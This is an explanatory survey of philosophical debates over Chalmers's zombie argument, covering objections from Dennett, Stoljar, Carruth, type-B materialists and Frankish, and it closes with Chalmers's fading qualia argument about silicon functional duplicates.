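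The last support is that nobody has an analysis of "conscious" that physical facts could satisfy. We can deduce from the physical facts that something is alive because being alive is roughly a matter of adapting, reproducing and metabolising. A similar analysis of consciousness would presumably define it by a role, such as making information available for report. Chalmers thinks this changes the subject, and says that one might as well define "world peace" as "a ham sandwich". He also argues that concepts defined by function have vague boundaries. Whether bacteria learn depends partly on how we choose to use the word "learn", but he thinks our choice of words doesn't affect whether there is something it is like to be a mouse. A functionalist can reply that Chalmers is assuming experience has a sharp boundary, and that functionalists have no reason to share this assumption.

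Chalmers admits that these five supports are partly redundant, and says that most of them follow once we grant that experience gives us something to explain beyond what an outside observer could find. Someone who doesn't grant this will see no contrast between experience and life and will think that "conscious" can be analysed by function, so the five supports will give them little reason to change their mind.

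### Have people imagined the whole zombie?

Dennett (1995) argues in *The Unimagined Preposterousness of Zombies* that philosophers who claim to conceive of zombies always underestimate the task and imagine something that violates their own definition. A zombie has to behave exactly as we do in every situation, so it must have a working counterpart of every human belief, including beliefs about pain, colour and the mystery of consciousness.

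Dennett argues that Flanagan and Polger made this kind of mistake when they called it highly unlikely that zombies would develop a vocabulary for mental states. If zombies behave exactly as we do, they are as likely to develop one as we were. Dennett describes another tempting mistake, which he tried out on his students. People suppose that a zombie would pull its hand off a hot stove but wouldn't be upset by the memory of the pain, or that it would mate but have no sexual fantasies. That may be true of a simple automaton. To exclude such automata, Dennett introduces the "zimbo", a zombie that can also monitor and reflect on its own internal states. Any zombie that behaves as we do would have to be a zimbo. It would dread the dentist, at least in the sense of doing and thinking everything that dread leads people to do and think. Dennett therefore asks anyone who believes they have found a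 difference between conscious people and zombies to check that it isn't just the difference between zimboes and simpler zombies.

Dennett thinks that once we imagine all this, there is nothing left to take away. He compares removing consciousness while leaving every cognitive system intact to removing health while leaving every bodily function intact. Anyone who thinks they can imagine removing only health must be picturing it as a separate module. In Dennett's view, consciousness is a large collection of abilities to handle information, and is no more a separate module than health is.

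A related complaint is that nobody can imagine billions of neurons in detail. Chalmers replies that we only need to imagine the system coarsely, provided that we include sophisticated perception, access to information and the ability to report it. However sophisticated we make these, he argues, the absence of experience seems just as coherent. His own zombie twin is awake, pays attention to things and reports on its internal states, so he hasn't made the students' mistake. Chalmers asks critics who think the unimagined detail matters in some other way to explain how.

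Dennett's examples weaken the evidence that zombies are conceivable. If professional philosophers keep imagining the wrong creature, the widespread feeling that zombies make sense must come partly from that mistake. But many people still find zombies coherent when they are described without the mistake. Dennett's only argument against zombies described this way is his comparison with health, which works only if experience, like health, consists in things functioning properly. He concedes that he can't prove that people would stop believing in zombies if they imagined them correctly.

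### The comparison with life

Dennett defends the functionalist claim, common to type-A materialists, that once we have explained the functions, nothing about experience is left to explain. If that is true on reflection, a being with all our functions and no experience is a contradiction. In 1996 he supported the claim with an example from the history of biology. Vitalists thought that living things needed something beyond physical mechanism. A vitalist might have argued, wrongly, that even a full account of growth and reproduction would leave a further "hard problem" of life. Today we can't make sense of an exact physical duplicate of a living cat, in the same surroundings, that isn't alive, and the idea of a zombie may one day seem just as confused.

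Chalmers answers that this gets the vitalists wrong. They mostly doubted that physical mechanisms could *perform* the functions of life, which was reasonable when nobody knew much biochemistry. They agreed that the functions were what needed explaining, and their doubts faded as biologists explained them. For example, C. D. Broad, a vitalist who also wrote about consciousness, thought that the functions of life needed a non-mechanical explanation. But he held that "being alive" just means behaving in certain ways, and that our only evidence of life is behaviour. He did not think the same of consciousness.

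A more stubborn vitalist might have said that even a complete account of the functions left out a vital spirit. Chalmers replies that the only reason to believe in the spirit was that it seemed to explain what living things do, so people could drop it when a better explanation came along. We didn't postulate experience to explain behaviour, so we can't drop it when we find another explanation of behaviour.

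This defeats the argument from the comparison, but it doesn't show that functionalism is false. A functionalist might find some other reason to think that nothing is left over. Chalmers complains that the usual reasons are circular. Georges Rey, for instance, argues that we have no reason to believe in qualia because we don't need them to explain behaviour, which assumes that only behaviour needs explaining.

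Others argue that explaining functions explains how the brain represents things, and that explaining representation in turn explains experience. Chalmers thinks this argument uses "representation" in two senses. In the first step, representing a tomato means responding to it appropriately, which we can explain by function, but this doesn't yet explain experience. In the second step, it means having an experience as of a tomato, which the explanation of functions leaves unexplained.

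In the end he admits that the dispute comes down to whether one thinks there is anything further to explain. He reports that in informal surveys, people who think there is outnumber those who don't by two or three to one, but the minority is too large for anyone to treat the point as common ground.

### What we may not know about matter

Stoljar offers physicalists a way to resist the premise without claiming that experience is a function. In an interview with 3:AM Magazine, he says that the other replies to the argument face fatal objections. His own reply begins with the hypothesis that we are ignorant of some type of physical, or at least non-experiential, fact that bears on consciousness.

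Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Ignorance and Imagination* recounts a fable of his that illustrates the idea. Some intelligent slugs live on a mosaic made entirely of triangular tiles and tiles shaped like pie slices. They can detect the triangles and the circles that the slices form, but not single slices. They might well decide that circles are something over and above the basic tiles, since they can conceive of all the triangles staying where they are without any circles. But they haven't conceived of all the *tiles* staying as they are without circles, because they have left out the slices. A slug who knew about the slices could work out where every circle was.

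On Stoljar's view we are in the slugs' position. A zombie has to match us in every physical respect, including those we haven't discovered. In *Against the Middle Ground*, Cutter states the objection in terms of P, the complete physical truth about the world. We don't know everything that P includes, even about the brain, so we can't know whether reasoning from P would lead to the truths about experience. When we think we conceive of a zombie, we may be conceiving only of a being that shares the physical properties we know about.

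Stoljar's appeal to our ignorance removes our grounds for saying that zombies are conceivable. That is enough to stop the argument, even though it doesn't show that zombies are inconceivable. *The role of ignorance in the problem of consciousness*, a critical review of his book, explains that Stoljar defends the use of conceivability arguments in general and thinks only that our ignorance undermines this one.

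Chalmers has a reply that doesn't depend on knowing what future physics will contain. He argues that:

1. Physical descriptions, present or future, describe structure and dynamics, meaning how things stand in relation to one another and how they change.
2. From truths about structure and dynamics we can deduce only further truths about structure and dynamics.
3. Truths about experience are not truths of that kind.

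Relativity and quantum mechanics changed physics enormously, but they did so by introducing new structures and new laws for how those structures change. If the next revolution does the same, it will leave us no closer to deducing experience. In *The epistemic approach to the problem of consciousness*, Stoljar considers an objection with a similar conclusion, that we may be ignorant of many things but not of anything relevant.

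A functionalist will answer Chalmers's reply by denying its third step. Stoljar can instead say that the missing facts concern the intrinsic nature of matter, not its structure. Chalmers accepts that P might then entail the truths about experience, but he classes this view as Russellian monism, not ordinary materialism. So his reply counts against the hope that more physics of the familiar kind will make zombies inconceivable, but it doesn't rule out the more radical suggestion that matter has an intrinsic nature that physics doesn't describe.

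### Powers that are also qualities

Carruth tries to find a contradiction in the idea of a zombie, starting from C. B. Martin and John Heil's theory of properties. Philosophers often distinguish a thing's dispositions, such as a glass's tendency to break when struck, from its qualities, which are what it is like in itself, whatever it might do. Martin and Heil hold that every property is both a disposition and a quality. On their view, the two are identical rather than separate parts of the property, so neither could vary without the other.

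Carruth then argues as follows. Chalmers says that physics describes structure and dynamics, which look like dispositions. He describes experiences as qualities. A zombie would therefore share all of a person's dispositions and lack some of the person's qualities. But if dispositions and qualities are identical, whatever has all the dispositions has all the qualities too. The idea of a zombie contains a contradiction, and since Martin and Heil argue for their theory by reasoning alone, reasoning alone can find it. (Carruth isn't saying that everything is conscious. On his view experiences are only one kind of quality.)

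He also explains why zombies seem conceivable. The Brains Blog's *Can we really imagine zombies?* quotes a post in which he asks us to imagine an exact duplicate of a mechanical clock, except that its hands run backwards. We can picture this, but a clock with the same parts in the same arrangement would run forwards. Carruth suggests that when we imagine zombies, we picture something that behaves as we do in every situation we would normally expect but differs from us in unusual ones. Such a thing could exist, but it wouldn't be a physical duplicate of us.

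Carruth's argument depends on Martin and Heil's theory, which some metaphysicians find hard to make sense of. Henry Taylor replied in 2017 that the argument fails even if the theory is true. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises his objection, Carruth relies on an implausible account of the difference between the physical and the phenomenal. Carruth has to treat "physical" and "dispositional" as covering the same properties. Taylor asks us to imagine a mind made of properties that take up no space, never affect ordinary matter and lie beyond the reach of any possible physics, but are disposed to interact with one another and produce thoughts. Nobody would call this physicalism, yet on Carruth's definition it would count as physicalism. Even if physics can study only dispositions, it doesn't follow that physics can study all of them.

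The contradiction disappears if there could be nonphysical dispositions. Suppose experiences are nonphysical properties, each both a disposition and a quality. A zombie would have all our physical properties but lack these experiences, so it would differ from us in dispositions as well as qualities, as Martin and Heil's theory requires. It could still behave as we do, because the missing dispositions might concern only other nonphysical properties, or might never be manifested.

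Carruth anticipated such a reply and thought it had an unwelcome consequence. On his view of causation, to produce something is to exercise a disposition. If our bodies produce our experiences in this way, a physical duplicate in the same surroundings should produce them too, so a defender of zombies has to say that our bodies don't produce our experiences. Taylor answers that a dualist can say that experiences emerge from the body in some other way, or that exercising a disposition doesn't guarantee its usual effect in every possible world. Both answers commit the dualist to further metaphysical claims, but neither involves the contradiction that Carruth's argument needs.

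### Which attacks beg the question

An argument against zombies begs the question if it relies on a premise that only someone who already thought zombies inconceivable would accept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes this charge against several older arguments. Verificationists hold that a sentence is meaningful only if someone could check whether it is true, and followers of Wittgenstein's private language argument hold that the use of a word must be open to public checking. Either principle would make talk of zombies meaningless, but only by ruling out from the start the way people who think zombies conceivable talk about experience. A critic who simply assumes behaviourism or functionalism begs the question too. An independent argument for functionalism would be fair and would count against zombies.

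By this test, Dennett's objection that people imagine the wrong creature does not beg the question, because it does not depend on any theory of consciousness. The same paper's comparison with health does, because it assumes that experience is a set of capacities. Carruth is entitled to his theory of properties, since he supports it on grounds unrelated to the mind, but by equating the physical with the dispositional he excludes some forms of dualism by definition. Stoljar assumes nothing about what experience is and asks only how we know that we are considering all the physical facts. Kirk's more recent attempt to show that zombies conflict with our ability to attend to and remember our experiences is also fair in form, because both sides accept that we have this ability.

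Physicalists make the same complaint in return. Chalmers mentions Robert Van Gulick's view that calling zombies conceivable now begs the question, because a good explanation of consciousness would make them inconceivable. Dennett asks for a defence of zombies that doesn't take the difference between them and us for granted. The homunculus-head example comes closest to meeting his demand, because we need accept only that it's an open question whether the homunculus-head is conscious, though someone who is sure that experience is nothing more than the right organisation won't accept even that.

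## Whether what can be conceived is possible

Even if zombies are conceivable, as Chalmers holds, his argument still needs the premise that if they are conceivable, they are metaphysically possible. Type-B materialists reject this premise, and their first example is usually water. On Kripke's account, water couldn't have been anything but H2O, yet chemists had to discover that it is H2O. So "water is not H2O" is conceivable in the strict sense but impossible. Philosophers call a truth like "water is H2O" an a posteriori necessity, meaning that it could not have been false but we need evidence to know it.

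A type-B materialist says the same about experience. With P again standing for the microphysical truths and Q for a truth about experience, "if P, then Q" might be necessary even though no amount of reasoning from P would lead anyone to Q. Zombies would then be conceivable but impossible, like water that is not H2O. (Kripke himself denied that the link between brain and experience is a necessity of this kind.)

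### Water and XYZ

In *The Two-Dimensional Argument Against Materialism*, Chalmers replies by examining what we imagine when we conceive that water is not H2O. We imagine, for example, a world where the clear, drinkable liquid in the oceans and lakes has a different chemical make-up, which philosophers call XYZ. There is no reason to think such a world is impossible. If Kripke is right, our only mistake is to describe it as a world where *water* is not H2O.

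That description is correct, however, if we think about the XYZ world in another way. If chemists discovered that the liquid in our oceans had been XYZ all along, we should conclude that water is not H2O. Here we treat the XYZ world as a hypothesis about how things really are, which Chalmers calls considering the world as actual. We consider it as counterfactual when we accept that our oceans contain H2O and ask what would have been true if they had contained XYZ instead. Kripke's answer is that they would have contained no water, only something that looked and tasted like it.

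A statement is primarily possible if it is true in some possible world considered as actual. It is secondarily possible, or metaphysically possible in the usual sense, if it is true in some possible world considered as counterfactual. "Water is not H2O" is primarily possible but not secondarily possible.

Kripke's other examples work the same way. Heat is the motion of molecules, but there is a possible world where something else causes the sensation of heat. If we discovered that our world was like that, we should say that heat is not the motion of molecules. Chalmers concludes that conceivability still implies possibility, and that these examples show only that we have to say which kind of possibility we mean. His principle is that whatever an ideal reasoner could conceive is *primarily* possible.

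| Statement | Conceivable? | Primarily possible? | Secondarily possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 + 2 = 5 | No | No | No |
| A pig is flying | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Water is not H2O | Yes | Yes | No |
| P is true and nobody has any experience | Yes, for Chalmers and type-B materialists | Chalmers says yes, type-B materialists no | Chalmers says yes unless Russellian monism is true, type-B materialists no |

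### From water to zombies

Physicalism is a claim about secondary possibility, because it requires that P could not have been true without Q. Showing that a zombie world is primarily possible therefore isn't enough to refute it. Chalmers's full argument, which he calls two-dimensional after the two ways of considering a world, includes a step to cover the difference:

1. It is conceivable that P is true and Q is false.
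2. If this is conceivable, it is primarily possible.
3. If it is primarily possible, then either it is secondarily possible or Russellian monism is true.
4. If it is secondarily possible, materialism is false.
5. So either materialism is false or Russellian monism is true.

The third step needs explaining. According to the second step, some possible world makes "P is true and Q is false" true when we consider that world as actual. A materialist can ask whether this world has our physics but lacks our experiences, or whether we have misdescribed it, as we misdescribe the XYZ world. We could have misapplied the words in Q or those in P.

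Chalmers thinks we are unlikely to be wrong about Q. A state that felt exactly like pain would be pain, whereas something can look and taste like water without being water. So a world that lacks experience when we consider it as actual also lacks it when we consider it as counterfactual.

The words in P may pick out different properties depending on whether we consider a world as actual or as counterfactual. Physicists identify mass by what it does, such as resisting acceleration, and "mass" may name whichever property does this in our world. In another world a different property, which Chalmers calls "schmass", might do the same job. Every statement in P about mass would be true of that world if we considered it as actual, but if we considered it as counterfactual, it would contain no mass. So the zombie world we imagine might share the structure of our physics but have different underlying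 properties.

A materialist who gives this reply has to say that the missing properties explain the missing experience. On this view, called Russellian monism, the structure of physics is not enough for experience, but that structure together with its underlying properties is. Chalmers can't rule the view out, so he includes it in his conclusion. He allows that it counts as a form of physicalism if the underlying properties are physical, but expects many physicalists to reject it.

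Philip Goff thinks this loophole weakens the zombie argument. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he prefers to argue from the possibility of ghosts, which are subjects of experience with no physical nature. Physicalists will probably answer that ghosts are no more conceivable than zombies.

Others look for the misdescription in Q. David Braddon-Mitchell suggests that "consciousness" names a suitable nonphysical property if there is one, and a physical property otherwise. If an oracle told us that the world is purely physical, he argues, we would conclude that consciousness is physical, not that we had never been conscious. Chalmers agrees, but thinks this is because we each already know from experience that we are conscious. It doesn't follow that anyone could infer consciousness from P by reasoning alone.

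### Necessities without a precedent

Most type-B materialists therefore have to reject the second step. They must say that no possible world makes "P is true and Q is false" true, whether we consider that world as actual or as counterfactual, even though reasoning alone can't rule the statement out. Chalmers calls a necessity like this a strong necessity. "Water is H2O" is not one, because the XYZ world makes it false when we consider that world as actual. So water is not a precedent for strong necessities, and type-B materialists need to find another or defend their view without one.

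Mathematics may provide counterexamples to the principle that whatever is conceivable is possible. Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some arithmetical truths unprovable. Mathematical truths are necessary, so the negations of these truths are impossible, even though the system can't rule them out. Chalmers replies that an ideal reasoner may still be able to know a truth that one system can't prove. He admits that some cases from higher set theory are harder to settle, but argues that in these cases we merely fail to rule something out, whereas we can also coherently imagine zombies. He can restrict his principle to what we can imagine in this fuller sense, but he then has to defend the stronger claim that we can imagine zombies in that sense.

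Another possible example of something conceivable but impossible is a world without God. Some theists believe that God exists necessarily but that reasoning alone can't prove it. Chalmers rejects this view, partly because it conflicts with his principle, though that reason won't persuade a theist. He also points out that the view wouldn't help a materialist, who has to show that experience is physical, not just that it necessarily accompanies our physics. If God exists necessarily, no world could have our physics without God, but that wouldn't make God physical. Similarly, if the laws of nature couldn't have been different, a dualist's laws linking brains to experiences would be necessary too, but experience would still be nonphysical.

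Chalmers also has a positive argument for his principle, based on how we use possible worlds. A physicist comparing theories thinks about worlds with different laws and works out what would happen in them. We can reason about zombies in the same way, whether or not they could really exist. To make sense of this reasoning, we need to recognise every world that we can coherently describe. Chalmers argues that these worlds, and the two ways of considering them, also account for Kripke's examples, so we don't need a second, smaller set of "really" possible worlds to explain anything. We would also have no reason to think that conceivability was a guide to the smaller set, which might contain any number of worlds, even just one.

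A type-B materialist can answer that the smaller set allows materialism to be true, and that we have other reasons to believe materialism. Chalmers grants that such reasons count for something, but he objects that type-B materialists call a connection an identity when it has the standing of a basic law of nature, since nothing deeper explains it. David Papineau replies that identities never need explaining. Chalmers answers that we can deduce other identities from more basic facts, since someone who knew all the physics could work out that water is H2O. Block and Robert Stalnaker deny this. If Chalmers is right about water, type-B materialism is still consistent, but it has to treat experience as a unique exception.

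### Phenomenal concepts

Many type-B materialists have tried to explain why experience should be an exception by appealing to phenomenal concepts, which we use to think about experiences in terms of what they are like. We might have two unconnected ways of thinking about a single brain state, one from neuroscience and one from having the experience. We could then easily conceive of the brain state without the experience, even though they would be the same thing. In *Phenomenal Concepts and the Explanatory Gap*, Chalmers (2006) calls this strategy perhaps the most attractive option for a physicalist, but argues that it can't work.

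Brian Loar gave the classic version in 1990. Someone can recognise a kind of cactus as "one of those" without realising that a botanist's description fits the same plant. Loar suggests that we recognise our experiences in a similar way, except that we recognise them directly, whereas we recognise the cactus by the experiences it gives us. Papineau holds that a phenomenal concept contains the experience it refers to, much as a quotation contains the word it refers to. The concept has the form "that state", and the experience itself fills in which state is meant. Christopher Hill holds that we think about experiences and physical processes with different mental faculties, so we should expect to be able to conceive of one without the other.

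Explaining how we conceive of zombies doesn't show that they are impossible. Chalmers points out that psychologists could also explain how we conceive of red squares, perhaps by separate processes for colour and shape, and nobody would infer that there can't be red squares. A type-B materialist has to explain why what we can conceive misleads us about experience in particular.

Chalmers's main objection is a dilemma meant to cover every version. Let C be whatever special feature of our concepts the physicalist appeals to. For the strategy to work, physics must be able to explain C, and C must explain our epistemic situation, which includes the fact that we know things about experience that we can't deduce from physics. Chalmers then argues:

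1. If we can conceive of physical duplicates of ourselves without C, then physics can't explain C.
2. If we can't, then zombies have C. But zombies don't share our epistemic situation, so C can't explain it.
3. So either physics can't explain C or C can't explain our epistemic situation.

The dilemma assumes that zombies are conceivable, which type-B materialists accept, but not that they are possible. The most disputed claim is that zombies don't share our epistemic situation. Chalmers defends it with the example of Mary, Jackson's colour scientist. When Mary first sees something red, she learns what seeing red is like. When her zombie twin first sees red, the twin becomes able to sort red things from others, and can perhaps think "I am in *this* state now". But there is nothing it is like for the twin to see red, so she has nothing to learn that corresponds to Mary's discovery. If the twin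 also has C, C doesn't explain what Mary learned.

Some physicalists reply that the two Marys learn the same amount. Suppose a concept refers to whatever normally causes us to use it, and a belief counts as knowledge if we form it reliably. Zombie Mary's new concept would then refer to one of her brain states, and her beliefs about that state would be as true and as well founded as Mary's. Katalin Balog takes a similar view. She imagines "Yogis", conscious people who can directly recognise some of their brain states that don't feel like anything, and suggests that zombies could do the same. Chalmers answers that a Yogi learns only something trivial, roughly that this sort of brain state is this sort of brain state. He adds that we have reason to reject any theory that credits zombies with self-knowledge like ours. But the physicalist is trying to explain away the intuition that zombies lack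 something we know about, so Chalmers can't rely on it to settle the matter.

Another way to make the two Marys equal is to say that Mary learns less than we thought. Even someone who knew all the objective facts might not know that it is 8 p.m. now, and nobody takes this to show that the time is nonphysical. Perhaps Mary learns only that she is in *this* state now. Chalmers replies that ignorance about the time disappears from an outside point of view. A historian who knew every physical fact about that evening would know when everything happened, but might still not know what it was like for Mary to see red. This is a good reason to think that Mary learns more than which state she is in.

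A more modest reply is that C might explain why we have beliefs about experience, and why we can't deduce them from physics, without explaining why the beliefs are true. Zombies would have the corresponding beliefs, so physics could explain C. Chalmers agrees that C might explain this, but says that his arguments against materialism start from what we *know* about experience. Explaining our beliefs doesn't show how a purely physical being could have that knowledge.

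The last reply is to admit that physics can't explain C. Chalmers thinks this is the most reasonable course for a type-B materialist. Someone who already accepts an unexplained identity between experiences and brain states can accept a second one for phenomenal concepts. But then the account of phenomenal concepts gives no reason to accept the first identity. It only adds detail to the view that type-B materialists already hold.

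### Zombie philosophers

In 1999 Balog used zombies to argue against the zombie argument. Chalmers's zombie twin presumably publishes the same argument, but the twin's conclusion is false because everything in his world is physical. The argument is valid, so at least one of the twin's premises must be false. Balog argues that if Chalmers's premises were true, his twin's would be true as well. So Chalmers also has a false premise, and she thinks it is the one linking conceivability to possibility.

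Chalmers replies that his argument has an unstated premise, that someone is conscious, which is true when he says it and false when his zombie twin does. On his view, if two zombies argued about whether they were conscious in any more than a functional sense, the one who said no would be right. Balog holds instead that a zombie's word "consciousness" refers to a brain state, so the twin's statement is true. Her argument therefore depends on what zombies' thoughts and words refer to, the same disputed question as in the case of Zombie Mary.

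### Anti-zombies and shombies

Other critics take Chalmers's principle and use it to argue for physicalism. Frankish (2007), in *The anti-zombie argument*, introduces "anti-zombies", which are physical duplicates of us, with all our experiences, in a world that contains nothing nonphysical. If physicalism is true, we are anti-zombies ourselves. His argument copies the original:

1. Anti-zombies are conceivable.
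2. If anti-zombies are conceivable, they are metaphysically possible.
3. If anti-zombies are metaphysically possible, consciousness is physical.
4. So consciousness is physical.

The mere possibility of an anti-zombie world could show what consciousness is actually like, though this may seem odd. In such a world the physical facts guarantee experience, so no possible world has those physical facts without it. Our world has the same physical facts, so they must guarantee experience here as well.

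The zombie argument and the anti-zombie argument can't both be sound. If zombies are possible, anti-zombies are not, and vice versa, so if everything conceivable is possible, at most one of the two is conceivable. Frankish concludes that conceivability doesn't guarantee possibility.

Peter Marton and Scott Sturgeon had already argued similarly, starting from the claim that it is conceivable that "if P, then Q" is *necessary*. Chalmers objected that conceiving of this requires conceiving of a whole range of possible worlds, not just of what happens in one. Frankish avoids the problem by asking us only to imagine a world where experiences are, say, brain states. The claim about other worlds follows from this but isn't part of what we imagine.

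In *The Conceivability of Shombies*, Brown describes much the same creature, which he calls a shombie, but draws a different conclusion. He is willing to grant that whatever is ideally conceivable is possible, but denies that we know zombies are ideally conceivable. We know only that they *seem* conceivable to some people, and shombies seem conceivable too. Brown suspects that people's intuitions follow the theory they already accept, and would rather we worked on the brain and on particular theories of consciousness.

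One reader of Brown's post objected that showing zombies to be possible takes only one zombie world, whereas showing shombies to be possible requires that there be none, just as it is easier to find a white crow than to establish that all crows are black. Brown answers that in each case we conceive of a single world, and that each world rules out the other in the same way.

Douglas Campbell, Jack Copeland and Zhuo-Ran Deng generalised the point in 2017. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary, they argue that every conceivability argument has a mirror argument, which we can reject only by undermining the original. They conclude that all conceivability arguments are "logically bankrupt". Frankish's case against the zombie argument doesn't depend on this general claim.

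### What it costs to deny that anti-zombies are conceivable

To keep both his principle and his claim that zombies are conceivable, Chalmers has to deny that anti-zombies are conceivable. He argues this against Marton and Sturgeon. He allows that we may be unable, at first glance, to rule out that consciousness is physical, but he thinks an ideal reasoner could, because we can know his principle itself by reasoning. Together, the principle and the conceivability of zombies imply that the physical facts don't guarantee experience.

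This reply requires Chalmers to find a contradiction in the idea of a conscious being with no nonphysical properties, because he puts the same burden of proof on those who say that zombies are inconceivable. He can't simply point out that people find it hard to imagine how experience could be physical. As Frankish says, it is much harder to imagine that Ronald Reagan and Freddie Mercury were the same person than that they were two people, but reasoning alone rules out neither.

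Chalmers also cannot rule out anti-zombies by appealing to the conceivability of zombies. A physicalist could reverse the reasoning, starting from the conceivability of anti-zombies and concluding that zombies are inconceivable. Chalmers could look for a separate argument against physicalism to rule out anti-zombies, but Frankish replies that the zombie argument would then add nothing to the case against physicalism.

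Many people have thought as hard about physicalism as others have about zombies, and found no contradiction in it. Chalmers also has to explain away this evidence, even though he relies on the same kind of evidence himself.

He might answer that the two cases are not equally strong, because his argument that we can't deduce experience from structure and dynamics doesn't rest on how things seem. If that argument is sound, we have a reason to think that zombies are ideally conceivable and no matching reason for anti-zombies. Functionalists reject it. Frankish's argument is therefore effective against anyone who relies only on the intuition that zombies make sense, but less effective against someone who can defend the argument from structure and dynamics.

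### What philosophers believe

In *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, Bourget and Chalmers collected the views of 1,785 English-speaking philosophers on 100 questions. Of those who answered the question on zombies, about 37% accepted or leaned towards the view that they are conceivable but not metaphysically possible, about 24% that they are possible, and 16% that they are inconceivable. The rest gave some other answer. The first survey, in 2009, had almost the same results, which Gizmodo lists as 35.6% for conceivable but not possible, 23.3% for possible, 16.0% for inconceivable and 25.1% for other answers.

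In both surveys, about three in five of the philosophers who considered zombies conceivable thought they were impossible. More philosophers rejected the step from conceivability to possibility than denied that zombies are conceivable, though neither group was a majority of all respondents.

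## Whether a functional duplicate made of other material would be conscious

Chalmers thinks that zombies are metaphysically possible. He also thinks that a silicon machine with the same functional organisation as your brain would in fact be conscious. These views are consistent because he thinks the machine would be conscious under the laws of our world, while zombies could exist only under different laws. Similarly, we can conceive of a world without relativity, but that isn't evidence against relativity in ours.

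Denying that zombies are possible also leaves the question open, because a physicalist can still think that a silicon duplicate would not be conscious. Only people who define experience by its function can answer the question without further argument.

Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, defends the principle of organisational invariance, which holds that any system with the same functional organisation as a conscious system, at a fine enough grain, has exactly the same kind of experiences. A description of functional organisation lists the system's components, their possible states, and the rules by which each component's next state depends on the inputs and on the previous states of all the components. It also specifies how the outputs depend on those states, but not what the components are. The grain is fine enough if the description determines how the system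 would behave in any circumstances, and Chalmers expects that a neuron-by-neuron description of the brain would do. The two systems must also be in corresponding states at the time, since otherwise a sleeping twin might count as sharing your organisation.

The principle does not apply to silicon if no silicon system could do what a brain does. Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025) note in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* that even a perfect silicon duplicate of a human is not obviously possible, since it would breathe out sand in an oxygen-rich atmosphere. Chalmers claims only that such duplicates would be conscious if they existed.

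Intuition doesn't help much in deciding whether a functional duplicate would be conscious. Many people feel sure that the homunculus-head, with little people in place of neurons, would experience nothing. Chalmers replies that it is just as strange for a hundred billion neurons to produce experience, yet they do. He tries to resolve the disagreement with two thought experiments.

### Replacing neurons one at a time

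Suppose that Robot, a silicon duplicate of you, has no experience. Chalmers imagines a series of people between you and Robot. The first differs from you only in having a chip in place of one neuron. The chip takes in the electrical and chemical signals the neuron would have received and sends out the ones it would have sent. The next person has chips in place of two neighbouring neurons, and so on until no neurons remain. Everyone in the series has the same functional organisation, so they all behave alike.

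Suppose each of them is at a basketball game with a headache. You see bright red and yellow uniforms and hear the crowd shouting, while Robot, by assumption, experiences nothing. Between you and Robot, experience must vanish suddenly or fade, unless it remains all the way and Robot is conscious after all.

If conscious experience vanishes suddenly as neurons are replaced one by one, then replacing a single neuron takes someone from vivid experience to none. Chalmers finds this hard to believe, because no fundamental law we know of contains a jump like that, and any place for the jump would be arbitrary. We could also replace that neuron bit by bit and find a few molecules on which all of the person's experience depended.

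If experience fades, someone halfway along, whom Chalmers calls Joe, sees pale pink where you see bright red. He hears only a distant rumble and feels only a twinge in his head. But Joe has your functional organisation, so he exclaims at the bright uniforms and complains about the noise. He says this sincerely, because he also judges that the colours are bright. He is conscious and rational but wrong about nearly everything he is experiencing. Chalmers thinks this is so implausible that we should conclude that experience doesn't fade and that Robot is conscious.

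This conclusion depends on two assumptions about experience and judgment:

1. A conscious being who has the right concepts, and who is neither distracted nor irrational, can form reasonably accurate judgments about its own experience.
2. What someone believes and judges depends on how their brain or its replacement is functioning.

Chalmers presents the first as a regularity that we observe in ourselves and others. He accepts that a being like Joe involves no contradiction.

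John Searle denied the second. He imagined a patient who, as the chips go in, realises that he is going blind and wants to cry out, but hears his own voice say that he sees a red object. Chalmers answers that there is nowhere for this thought to occur. Joe's remaining neurons do exactly what they do in you, and in you they help to produce the thought that this is a nice game. Searle surely didn't mean that the chips were thinking the new thought. A dualist who believes that thoughts can occur independently of the brain's functioning could still agree with Searle.

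### Does the first assumption beg the question?

Block objects to the claim that Joe's reasoning is in working order. Mogensen (2025) explains in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument* that Block thinks it natural to say that Joe's introspection is misfiring badly. Chalmers says that Joe's introspection works as well as yours because its organisation is the same. But someone who thinks that silicon can't support experience will also think that introspection can go wrong without any change in organisation, so Chalmers can't simply assume that Joe's doesn't.

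Everyone whose judgments we have found reliable had a brain made of neurons. People who doubt that Robot is conscious already distrust what it says about its experience, so they have little reason to trust the same claims from someone who is half Robot.

Some people who have gone blind insist that they can see, which looks like a real case of massive error about experience. Chalmers replies that their ability to form beliefs is damaged, and that they make things up in ways that Joe does not. The distinction is fair, but it again relies on judging Joe's mental health by his functional organisation.

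Mogensen's own reply avoids all three of Chalmers's options. Suppose that your experience of the game is a pattern of activity involving your whole brain. As chips replace neurons, it becomes less clear that the thing in your head is a brain, but there is no exact number of chips at which it stops being one. So halfway along the series it is indeterminate whether Joe has your vivid experience, but determinate that he has no other, so he never sees pale pink. Mogensen compares this to replacing a bronze statue of Aristotle with gold, bit by bit. At some point it is indeterminate whether there is still a bronze of Aristotle on the pedestal, but there is never a bronze of anybody else.

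On this account, nobody who is determinately conscious is wrong about their experience, so Chalmers's first assumption survives and Robot can still lack experience. But the account faces two objections. First, it requires borderline cases of consciousness, which many philosophers, including Chalmers, find hard to accept. Second, suppose surgeons replace only the neurons that handle vision. We might expect this to remove visual experience and leave the rest, in which case Joe would be blind without noticing and the original problem would return. Mogensen has to say that activity in one part of the brain produces experience only as part of the overall pattern, so visual experience can't disappear by itself.

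Some philosophers think that every vague word has a sharp boundary that we can't discover. Mogensen accepts that, on this view, experience vanishes at a single step, and offers another comparison to make this seem less strange. If you write "Teru is wearing brightly colored yellow socks" over and over with a lighter and lighter touch, the writing gets fainter but the socks it describes stay bright yellow, until there is no sentence left. Similarly, what carries an experience might weaken while what the experience presents stays the same.

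Mogensen shows that someone who thinks consciousness requires a biological brain can escape the argument, though not that such a person is right.

### A switch between two circuits

Even if Robot is conscious, it might experience blue where you experience red. The fading argument can't rule this out, because people in the middle of the series could experience intermediate colours without being wrong about how bright or varied their experiences were. Chalmers therefore gives a second argument, which he calls dancing qualia.

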